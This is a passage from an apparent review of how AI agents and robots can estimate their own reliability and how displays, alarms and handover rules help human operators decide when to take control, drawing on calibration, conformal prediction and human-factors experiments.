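Developers can also train a model to state better estimates. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) gave a small agent a reward of 1 − (c − Y)² for each step, where c was its stated confidence and Y was the eventual outcome of the whole task (1 for success, 0 for failure). The average reward is highest when the agent's stated confidence matches its chance of success. If it succeeds 60% of the time, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, while stating 90% gives 0.67.

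On a set of simulated household tasks, training cut the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate. The agent became better at predicting, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained harder. This kind of reliability estimate could therefore help an operator choose a level of autonomy before the work starts, but would be less useful for noticing that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

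Hathidara also found a simpler predictor that should serve as a baseline for such estimates. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained agent's confidence in two of three environments. Longer runs are more likely to fail, so falling confidence late in a run may reflect little more than how long the run has lasted. Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

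### Token probabilities and internal states

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens the model produced and use the result as a measure of confidence. This average can be a poor guide to correctness, because a model may spread its probability over several ways of writing the same correct answer or assign a high probability to a familiar-looking mistake.

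Other researchers look at the activity inside the model. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested three small coding models on command-line, database and Python tasks. Each time a model finished writing an action, the team recorded its internal state, a long list of numbers that the model computes while processing text. They averaged the states over all the actions in each run, compressed each average to 64 numbers and fitted a simple statistical model to predict whether a run succeeded.

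Token probabilities gave AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.70, and the internal states gave 0.65 to 0.84. With the largest model on command-line tasks, for instance, token probabilities gave 0.63 and the internal states gave 0.81. But for one model on command-line tasks, tracking how token probabilities changed during the run gave 0.70, compared with 0.65 for the internal-state average.

Users of most commercial AI models lack the access needed to read the models' internal states. The statistical model also requires past runs with known outcomes, and the team fitted and tested it separately for each combination of AI model and task type. Because the statistical model averages over a whole run, the results show that internal states can help sort finished work, but not how early they could be used to warn an operator.

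*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, October 2026) uses a second model to estimate confidence when a commercial agent's token probabilities are unavailable. If the agent proposes a refund, for example, an open model processes the same conversation and the proposed refund, and software reads the open model's token probabilities. One version of the method asks the open model whether the action is correct and uses the probability of "yes" as the estimate. Another measures how much the customer's request raises the probability of details such as the refund amount. If the request doesn't make the amount more likely, the amount may be wrong.

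On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the second model's "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. This was the most favourable case, with a large open model as the judge. Across five other datasets, a smaller judge's AUROC was on average only 0.022 higher than that of the agent's stated confidence. But when Zhao and colleagues took both a "yes" probability and a stated confidence from the same model, the probability's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets.

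Developers sometimes run an agent several times and treat agreement between the answers as confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that this worked poorly for two commercial agents, which produced the same action 94% to 96% of the time. By this measure, an agent that makes the same mistake on every run appears fully confident. For agents whose answers varied more, agreement worked about as well as the second model but cost more because each check required several runs.

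The second model can judge only actions that the agent proposes. If the agent should have issued a refund but did nothing, the second model has no action to score. Zhao and colleagues report that their method failed on a benchmark where most errors were omissions.

### Asking for help when several options are plausible

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's confidence into a decision about whether to ask for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it to robots that follow instructions in everyday language. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one they mean.

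The method works as follows:

1. Engineers collect a set of example situations and label the correct action in each.
2. A language model lists possible actions for each situation and assigns each one a probability.
3. Software finds a cut-off low enough for the correct action to clear it in the required share of the examples.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action that clears the cut-off. If only one remains, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

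With 400 examples and a target of 90%, the basic method sets the cut-off so that the correct action clears it in 361 of them, slightly more than 90% to allow for the limited sample. Suppose this gives a cut-off of 0.2. If the model assigns 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both clear it and the robot asks. If the model assigns 0.92 to the plastic bowl, only that action clears it and the robot goes ahead.

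The correct action is guaranteed to be among those the robot keeps in at least 90% of new situations, averaged over possible sets of examples. Ren and colleagues lower the cut-off a little further, which keeps more options, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets of examples they might have collected. The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, because the cut-off is based on how the model did on the examples. With a poor model, the robot keeps more options and asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the method needed 10% to 24% less help than the alternatives.

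The guarantee depends on new situations coming from the same mix as the examples. For the whole task to succeed 90% of the time, the person also has to answer correctly and the robot has to carry out the action properly. The 90% is an average over all situations, so the robot could be right 99% of the time with clear instructions and far less often with ambiguous ones.

Tasks with several steps are harder because what the robot does at one step affects what it faces at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each whole task as one example, scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies the same approach to a robot whose software checks possible actions before carrying them out.

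Multiplying the confidence at each step would be simpler, but it can give the wrong answer even when each step's confidence is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50% if both depend on the same coin landing heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

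### Unfamiliar conditions

All of these methods rely on a relationship between some signal and success that held in earlier cases or in a simulator. Good calibration on those cases doesn't show that the relationship will hold elsewhere. Suppose the search robot was rated 90% likely to get through wide gaps with a clear scanner picture, and it did get through 90% of them. In a flooded building, a wide gap may lead into deep water. The width and scanner picture look the same as before, so the rating is still 90%, but the robot may fail every time.

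Changing the machine, like changing the building, can make a reliability signal misleading. Before Hathidara trained the small agent, high token probabilities were a better sign of success than its stated confidence. After training, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.40 in one environment, a text-based game. A value below 0.5 means that they tended to be higher on runs that failed than on runs that succeeded. A display based on token probabilities would therefore have become misleading after an update that improved the agent's stated confidence.

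Harder tasks can also make an estimate less accurate. When Suvarna and colleagues moved to a more difficult benchmark, all three models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell. Overconfidence rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so the predictions did partly reflect the added difficulty.

An estimate can sometimes still tell successes from failures after the task changes. Zhao and colleagues fitted a method for combining their signals on other datasets, and it still reached an AUROC of 0.836 on hard programming problems not used in the fitting. But an estimate that still ranks tasks correctly may no longer give the right probabilities, and correcting them requires outcomes from the new conditions. In the flooded building, even 30 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10%.

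## How reliability is displayed

A reliability estimate is useful to an operator only if the display shows it in a form they can act on. The designer has to decide whether to show a long-run average or a current value, whether to use numbers, words, colours or alarms, and whether to describe the situation or recommend an action. Researchers have tested several of these choices on pilots flying in simulated icing conditions.

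### A fixed success rate or an updated one

Ice can make an aircraft's wing or tailplane stall, meaning it suddenly loses lift. The pilot needs to know where the ice is, because pushing the nose down helps in a wing stall but makes a tailplane stall worse. In a survey that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe, 93% of the regional airline pilots who replied said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but pilots cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit.

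*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested software that helps pilots detect ice and respond to it. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The first group knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the second also saw updates on its confidence in its current advice. The second group had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

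The aid's confidence was unusually informative. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), its advice was right 89% of the time when confidence was high and 25% when it was low. Many pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was the right choice three times out of four but meant they also rejected the advice that was right.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports a new experiment in which showing the software's confidence did not improve students' accuracy overall. The 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw whether the software was "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). When it was only somewhat confident, students took longer and rejected more of its wrong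 advice, but also more of its right advice.

The difference between 25% and 60% accuracy probably explains much of the contrast, because advice that is right 25% of the time should be rejected, but advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be correct than its opposite. A "somewhat confident" label could therefore help students only by prompting them to look for the mistake, and they did not get better at finding it. The students also had no other task to attend to, so they may have needed the labels less than a busy pilot would.

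*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) likewise found no benefit from showing a collision-avoidance aid's confidence beside its advice in a simulated ship-steering task. Explaining beforehand which factors the aid used seemed to help, although that result comes from a comparison with an earlier experiment.

A fixed success rate is a poor guide when reliability changes, because operators may not notice the change themselves. In Holland and Neyedli's *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), 80 people worked with an assistant whose reliability fluctuated. Their trust barely changed, even though they received performance feedback throughout.

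One compromise is to show a separate rate for each kind of task. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes doing this using records of which model's answers people preferred on similar requests. Gu did not test the display on users, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

### Words, numbers and AI answers

A phrase such as "somewhat confident" is quick to read, but one user may take it to mean 40% and another 80%. In the vehicle experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by telling the students what each label meant, but chatbot users rarely get such an explanation.

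The wording of a hedge can affect how people respond to it. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), however, describes a study in which hedging lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving their accuracy. It also cites evidence that a model's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence does.

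Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays would help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI-written answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw a bar for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a rating for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw red shading behind uncertain words.

People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram did not increase agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

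Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without outside sources, but it did not make their answers more accurate. The estimates may be part of the reason, since the team deliberately kept the overconfidence that AI models often show. The three displays also used different methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the format from that of the estimate.

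Citations can have a similar drawback. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the sources offer little support for the answer.

### Describing the problem or recommending an action

A *status display* describes the situation, and a *command display* recommends what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder compared the two in an earlier icing experiment, which Bragg and colleagues summarise. Nine pilots had a status display that showed where the ice was, nine had a command display, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, with ice on the wings in eight, ice on the tailplane in eight and no ice in four. The aid was right 70% of the time.

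Pilots with either display did better than pilots with no aid when the display was accurate. They did worse when it was inaccurate, especially if they had the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar. Across both displays, the stall rate was 18% with accurate information, 89% with inaccurate information and 30% with no aid.

At 70% reliability, those stall rates average about 39% (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), so the pilots would probably have stalled less often with no aid. If the rates stayed the same, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it.

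The status display may have done less harm because the pilots still had to choose a response, which gave them a chance to notice that the diagnosis didn't fit. But choosing takes time, so Bragg and colleagues suggest that a command display may be better when a pilot must react immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action. They favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very serious consequences.

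A recommendation also depends on how its designer weighs the possible mistakes. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings with advice from a robot. Each search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but light armour added a 20-second penalty if there were gunmen inside. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot detected them correctly 70% of the time. If it found none, it recommended light armour.

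After such a report, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen. A search in light armour would therefore take 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, 2 seconds longer than a search in heavy armour. The robot's report was the best guess about the building, but its recommendation was bad advice for anyone who had no other information. The participants could not calculate this because they did not know the robot's error rate.

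In some missions the robot also showed seven thermal images from inside the building. Akash and colleagues used participants' choices and response times to estimate their trust and workload. In most situations the images made participants more likely to stop trusting the robot, which helped them avoid following bad advice. The images also tended to keep workload high.

### Why operators ignore alarms

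An alarm is the simplest display, because it is either on or off. Suppose 1% of a coding agent's steps are failing. An alarm catches 95% of the failing steps and also goes off on 5% of the good ones. Over 10,000 steps, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing steps | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good steps | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16%. In general, if a share p of steps are failing, and the alarm catches a share h of them and goes off on a share f of good steps, then

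P(failing | alarm) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The same alarm would be right 68% of the time if 10% of steps failed, but less than 2% of the time if 0.1% failed. Making the agent more reliable therefore makes the alarm right less often, unless the alarm is improved too.

Hospitals already have this problem with alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was deteriorating, and some wards switched alarms off.

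Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments on it with 256 people. Most participants left many alarms unanswered when at most half were right and there was no way to check them. Some people ignore all unreliable alarms. Others use *probability matching*, answering about the same share of alarms as they expect to be right.

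Under probability matching, a user would answer 16% of the coding agent's alarms. Since the user cannot tell which alarms are right, they would also answer only about 16% of the right ones. The alarm catches 95% of failures, but the user would respond to only about 15% of them (0.95 × 0.16). Answering every alarm would take about six checks per failure found, which is well worth it if a check takes a minute and a failure wastes a day's work.

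Participants ignored alarms far less often when Manzey and colleagues let them check the alarms against other data. This held even when checking took more effort, although a heavier workload from other tasks affected how people responded. An alarm should therefore come with the evidence needed to judge it, such as the robot's camera picture or the command the coding agent is about to run.

Designers can also reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but they then miss more real events. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* gives an example using recordings from wearable motion sensors. For each short stretch of data, software estimated the probability that the person was getting out of bed, which was happening in about 2% of stretches. With a threshold of 0.20, the software caught 94% of those stretches and gave 4.0 false alarms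 an hour. With a threshold of 0.70, it gave only 0.7 false alarms an hour but caught 87% of the stretches.

### Graded warnings and the middle band

A graded display separates probable failures from possible ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students had to decide whether to repair containers while also doing arithmetic. All of the systems flagged 68 of 100 containers, of which about 29 were faulty, but they used different numbers of colours:

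| System | Warning | Share that were right | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, mainly because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant reduction in the number of faulty containers that students missed, which would usually be the more serious error in a real plant.

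The scoring helps explain this. Students lost two points for either an unnecessary repair or a missed fault, so repairing a container made sense only if it was more likely than not to be faulty. About six of the 34 yellow containers in the four-stage system were faulty, so ignoring yellow was the better choice, and students treated it much like green. Ignoring yellow would have been a bad policy if a missed fault had lost them ten times as many points as an unnecessary repair. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well, since students in effect used the four stages as two.

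A middle band is useful only if it changes what the operator does. The search robot's amber band (0.5 to 0.7) does not specify whether the driver should keep watching, slow the robot down or take over. Drivers may respond differently, and a driver with other work to do may not respond at all. Attaching an action to the band, such as looking at the camera picture before sending the robot to another waypoint, would be clearer. The thresholds should then be where the best action changes, which depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

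Designers also have to stop the colour changing with every noisy reading, and they often do this by *smoothing*, or averaging recent readings. The icing software that Bragg and colleagues describe, for instance, averaged its inputs over five seconds. If the search robot's bar did the same, a one-second dip from 0.9 to 0.3 would lower the displayed score only to 0.78, and the bar would stay green.

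Averaging the score delays the warning. If the score dropped from 0.9 to 0.3 and stayed there, a bar showing the five-second average would take about 1.7 seconds to leave green and 3.3 seconds to turn red. With a 30-second average, the bar would be much steadier but would take 20 seconds to turn red. Some hospital alarms instead sound only when an abnormal reading persists, and *From perception to response* describes the same trade-off between fewer interruptions and faster warnings.

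## Whether operators switch at the right moments

An operator should take over when they would do better than the machine, even after accounting for any other work they have to drop, and hand control back when the machine would do better. Few experimenters judge every switch by this standard. Most compare the results of whole runs, or measure how much people drove by hand while the robot was performing poorly.

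### Switching compared with a fixed level

Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, tested whether being able to switch helps at all. Their 23 participants each drove a simulated robot through a maze and back three times: once with a joystick, once by setting waypoints, and once switching freely between the two. In one part of the maze, the team added noise to the laser scanner, which made the robot navigate badly. In another, the operator had to compare pairs of rotated 3D shapes, which took priority over driving. The screen didn't show the robot's reliability, so operators had to judge the robot from its camera picture and its position on the map.

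| Control | Average time | Average collisions | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 s | 2.4 | 48 |
| Waypoints only | 484 s | 0.6 | 35 |
| Free switching | 414 s | 0.6 | 41 |

Operators who could switch freely between the joystick and waypoints were faster than with either alone, and had as few collisions as with waypoints alone. Switching at random would probably have given times between those for the joystick and the waypoints, so these operators seem to have chosen their moments well. However, switching took more effort than setting waypoints, and participants described it as "more stressful and demanding", though also as "more fun".

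The experiment made it fairly easy to choose when to switch. The scanner noise that impaired the robot never came at the same time as the shapes that distracted the operator, so one of the two was always fit to drive. Participants had also practised until they could finish a training course in every mode, within a time limit and without collisions, while coping with both problems. Even so, free switching saved only 16 seconds (about 4%) compared with the joystick, though it had a larger benefit in reducing collisions.

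Switching did not bring the same benefit in an experiment with a robot swarm. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots with Varied Levels of Autonomy*, Nam, Li and colleagues had 20 people search for hidden targets with 32 simulated robots. The average number of targets found in five minutes was 74.3 when people steered the swarm by hand, 55.6 when the swarm used its own search algorithm, and 66.4 when both modes were available.

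With both modes available, participants left the search to the algorithm for 38% of the time. Combining the two fixed results in that proportion gives

0.62 × 74.3 + 0.38 × 55.6 ≈ 67.2

which is almost the same as the actual result. The timing of the switches therefore seems to have gained the participants nothing. The calculation is only approximate, because it assumes that each mode finds targets at a steady rate.

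The participants mostly followed the software's advice. An alert appeared if the swarm had found three or fewer targets in the last 15 seconds. If the poor results continued, the software recommended changing mode and started a ten-second countdown. If the participant had not changed mode by the end of the countdown, the software did so, although the participant could reverse the change. Participants almost never switched without a recommendation, and Nam and colleagues report that participants followed 99% of the recommendations. That figure presumably includes many switches that the software made and participants merely accepted, because the software made about five of the 11 or 12 switches in an average run.

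A search with a low count is going badly, but the other mode would not necessarily do better. When someone steering by hand reached an area with few targets, the software recommended switching to an algorithm that usually searched worse than they did. Participants who followed this advice responded promptly to the display but often switched to the worse method.

### Failures early and late in a run

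A team that included the roboticist Holly Yanco studied how people respond when a robot's reliability changes partway through a run. Participants drove a real robot through a slalom course while doing enough other work that they needed the robot's autonomous mode to finish in time. The autonomous mode became unreliable during some parts of the run, and participants could switch to a mode in which they shared the driving with the robot. Their pay depended on how quickly they finished, how many objects they hit, how many wrong turns the robot made and how much of the other work they completed.

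Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, varied when the robot was unreliable. The unreliable periods affected people's trust and how often and when they switched. Trust was more strongly related to the participants' own actions than to the robot's performance. An operator who has just made a mistake might therefore trust the robot differently, even though its driving has not changed.

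In a later experiment, participants also rated their trust during the run. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) found that early failures reduced trust in a way that questionnaires completed after the run did not detect, and that trust is slow to change. If operators' behaviour follows their trust, they may continue to supervise a robot closely after it has recovered from a failure in the first minute, and they may be slow to notice when a robot that has driven well for ten minutes no longer does.

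The same experiment tested an indicator of the robot's confidence. Twelve people drove without it and 16 drove with one of two versions. According to Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, people with the indicator divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched more often and had a higher workload, but their trust was no different. However, a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that status feedback can improve trust.

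People can act on a reliability indicator without changing their general opinion of the robot. For example, a driver who still considers the robot fairly good may take over for the next ten metres because the indicator has dropped.

However, the people without the indicator were 37 years old on average, and those with it were 22. Younger participants might have been quicker to switch modes even without the indicator, so it may not explain the whole difference.

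Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. This should reduce the extra workload, but a blank screen could then mean either that the robot is working properly or that the software has missed a failure.

### A confidence report before the task

Conlon and colleagues tested a report of the robot's confidence that the operator sees before the robot sets off. They recruited 155 people online to take a simulated robot across a grid of craters and debris. Participants could let the robot drive, steer it themselves or abort the task, and could switch between the first two at any time. In some tasks they saw no report. In others, one group saw the robot's confidence calculated from its simulations, while a second group saw labels chosen at random. The team also made some robots drive badly by having them choose half their moves at random.

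Participants lost the robot in a crater significantly less often when they saw a calculated report than when they saw none, but the effect was modest. Conlon and colleagues express its size as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. They print a value of 0.22, but their test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks gives

V = √(19.8 / 904) ≈ 0.15

The same calculation gives about 0.36 for the difference between robots that drove well and those that drove badly, so improving the driving made more difference than adding the report.

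Participants also aborted more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks they gave up. Aborting saves the robot and may be the right decision if the route is hopeless, but it does not get the robot to its goal.

To measure how people divided the driving, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves that the robot made, R, with the number that the participant made, H:

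control share = (R − H) / (R + H)

The result is +1 if the robot makes every move and −1 if the person does. If the robot makes 24 moves and the person makes 8, it is 0.5.

Participants did more of the driving when the robot's reported confidence was "bad" or "very bad" than when it was "fair" or better. But they tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate. Someone might steer a robot that needed no help because a random label was "very bad", or leave it heading for a crater because the label was "very good". Each person did only about eight tasks, so they had little chance to notice that the labels were random.

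Even the calculated reports may have misled some participants. As Conlon and colleagues describe them, the simulations assumed the robot would follow its normal plan, so a robot that chose half its moves at random would have done worse than its report predicted.

Participants still let the robot drive some of the way when its reported confidence was poor. Conlon and colleagues suggest studying whether reports bias people towards using automation, but the scoring rules are another possible explanation. Participants started each task with 5 points. They lost all 5 if the robot fell into a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. Someone who steered the robot across all 30 columns of the grid would have had at most 2 points left. Letting the robot drive the whole way would earn more points on average if its chance of success was above 40%, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. A participant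 could sensibly accept those odds for a few bonus points, but the owner of an expensive robot probably would not.

A report made before the task can also go out of date, for example if debris falls across the route after the robot sets off. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024) describes a follow-up method in which the robot compares what it observes with what it predicted, and recalculates its confidence when the two differ too much. The team tested the calculations in simulated and real navigation but showed the updates to people only in a small demonstration, so it is still unknown how well operators would respond to them.

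### A health bar during the task

Ramesh and colleagues tested a health bar that updates throughout the run. Eight people drove the simulated search robot once with the bar and once without it, while comparing rotated shapes on a second screen. When the robot's health score was below 0.7, they steered by hand 65% of the time with the bar and 45% of the time without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

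A rough check using the published averages suggests that most of the extra manual driving with the bar came when the score was low, as the designers intended, rather than throughout the run. Participants drove by hand for 49% of the whole run with the bar and 40% without it. Excluding the time when the robot was unhealthy, they seem to have driven by hand for about 24% of the remaining time with the bar and 21% without it.

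It is less clear whether the extra steering helped. The robot was unhealthy for 62% of the run with the bar and 78% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). Average completion time was almost identical, at 174 seconds with the bar and 175 without it. Accuracy on the shapes fell from 95% without the bar to 90% with it (p = 0.02), perhaps because the bar gave people one more thing to look at.

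With only eight participants, even the significant results are uncertain. Ramesh and colleagues found two significant results in 13 comparisons, but testing each at the 5% level would produce 0.65 on average even if the bar had no effect. They also appear to have used one arena for the runs with the bar and another for the runs without it, so differences between the arenas could have affected the results.

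A more basic limitation of the 65% figure is that the health score itself determined which moments counted as unhealthy. The figure therefore measures how closely people's steering followed the bar, not whether they took over when the robot needed help. If the score was wrong, a driver who ignored it may have made the better decision.

One participant found red and green clear but did not know what to do when the bar was amber. Others wanted the bar to blink, shake or make a sound when the score was low. Such an alert might let the driver concentrate on other work between warnings, though Ramesh and colleagues did not test one.

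### Operators who wait for a prompt

Some operators do not step in even when the problem is obvious. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) studied an on-screen character that listens to people talk about subjects such as their holidays. It replies with short remarks and questions, and a remote operator can take over and speak through it.

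In pilot experiments, the team asked operators to take over whenever they felt the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated these conversations no better than fully automatic ones.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that the operators were unfamiliar with the system, were reluctant to interrupt a conversation, or could not tell when to step in. A reliability display could help an operator who cannot tell when to step in, but it might help less if the operator has noticed the silence and feels that interrupting would be rude.

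The team then added prompts for the operator to take over, each with a reason. A prompt appeared, for example, when the user was silent for more than four seconds or the character gave three stock replies in a row. In the main experiment, 20 people talked to the character with prompted takeovers and another 20 to the fully automatic version. The operator took over a median of 4.5 times in eight minutes and spoke for about three seconds each time. Users rated the prompted version significantly higher for empathy and interest. Its ratings for naturalness, timing and overall satisfaction were also higher, but not significantly.

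These results do not show that prompts would have helped the reluctant operators in the pilots. A single operator, who knew the purpose of the experiment, handled all 20 conversations and could take over only when prompted. The users also knew that a person was listening, which could have raised their ratings for empathy and interest even if the operator said very little.

The prompts let the operator help without taking over for long. Of the 16 users who experienced a takeover, 12 agreed that takeovers improved the conversation. Ten agreed that the timing was appropriate, and four disagreed.

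### Stepping in too early

Operators can also be too quick to intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four networks of tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person could help the robot only once per network, by giving it a waypoint. Everyone watched the same recording until they intervened. The team then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnels the robot would explore.

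Novices intervened significantly earlier than the two more experienced groups. Their help made no significant difference to the area the robot explored, whereas the more experienced groups helped it explore more than it did alone. Experienced operators tended to give the robot time to recover, though one still thought afterwards that it might have corrected itself if they had waited longer.

The experienced operators were also better at pointing the robot away from where it had got stuck, so timing was only part of the difference. In one network, novices and intermediates directed it into a narrow tunnel without recognising the difficulty. An operator can therefore notice a failure at the right moment and still choose a bad remedy.

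The novices did not seem aware of this. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced operators 6.8, and intermediates 4.2. Yet the intermediates' interventions worked better than the novices'. An operator's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether they should take over.

The rule of one intervention per network probably made early interventions look worse than they would be in practice. A novice who intervened when the robot briefly hesitated could do nothing when it later got stuck, whereas a real operator could step in again.

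In one of the four networks, the robot explored more on its own than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until late in the run, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this mistake. Most of the others would have done better to leave the robot alone.

Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help, and the preference was especially strong among novices. But novices may not always use the information a robot gives them. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which novices ignored a robot's stated confidence. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the less experienced participants said they responded more to the colours. A coloured bar that changes during the task may be easier to use than a written report, but neither experiment compared the two.

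### From short experiments to real work

In all of these experiments, the robots had problems often. In Chiou and colleagues' maze, the scanner noise occurred twice in about seven minutes, and in Ramesh and colleagues' arenas the robot was unhealthy for most of the run. Participants therefore had good reason to watch closely and plenty of practice at taking over. Someone supervising a robot that fails once a month has much less reason to watch and much less practice, and might switch later or less skilfully.

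The largest experiment used the simplest robot, a marker on a grid. Experiments with more realistic robots had between eight and 28 participants, enough to detect large effects but not to measure their size precisely. Chiou and colleagues moved from a real robot to a simulated one partly because changing daylight and battery charge made it harder to compare participants. But the simulator also removed some of the variation that makes a real robot's reliability hard to judge. They later tested letting either the operator or the software switch the autonomy level, in one experiment in simulation and another with a real robot.

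Operators' tendency to follow a display or prompt is the finding most likely to carry over to other settings, because it appeared with a real robot, simulated robots and a swarm, and among both students and people recruited online. How much this tendency helps is harder to predict, because it depends on whether the operator is better than the machine at that moment. Chiou and colleagues' operators could take over when the scanner was noisy, while the novices in the tunnels could contribute little.

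None of these experiments involved a coding agent, but a user who does not understand the code may be in much the same position as those novices. They could respond to a falling confidence rating immediately and still make the program worse. They might do better to stop the agent and ask a more experienced programmer for help.

The results also matter for engineers who want software to do the switching, because it can be built to copy people. Miller, Gebrekristos and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Human-Robot Information Streams to Inform Dynamic Autonomy Allocation*, collected examples of people changing a robot's level of autonomy and used them as the correct answers when studying which signals should trigger a change. Chiou and colleagues likewise proposed training software on the switches from their maze experiment. Their operators would be reasonable to copy, since they did better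 when they could switch freely than in either fixed mode. But software trained on Kawai and colleagues' pilot operators could learn to do nothing during a long silence.

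## Rules for deciding when control should change hands

Engineers can calculate when a switch is worth making instead of training software to copy operators. They need to know the machine's chance of failing, the person's chance of failing, the loss caused by the switch itself, and the chance that the person takes over in time.

### When a switch is worth its cost

Suppose the search robot is heading into rubble and the driver could take over. Let p be the chance that the robot fails if it stays in control, h the chance that the driver fails after taking over, L the loss from a failure, and c the loss from switching, which includes the other work the driver has to drop. The driver takes over in time with probability s. Otherwise, the result is the same as if the robot had stayed in control.

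Without a switch, the expected loss is pL. With a switch, it is

c + shL + (1 − s)pL

The switch lowers the expected loss when

s(p − h)L > c

or, solving for p, when

p > h + c / (sL)

If the penalty is 1,000 points for a failure and 30 points for a switch, and the driver fails 2% of the time, the driver should take over once the robot's chance of failing exceeds 5%, provided they are certain to do so in time.

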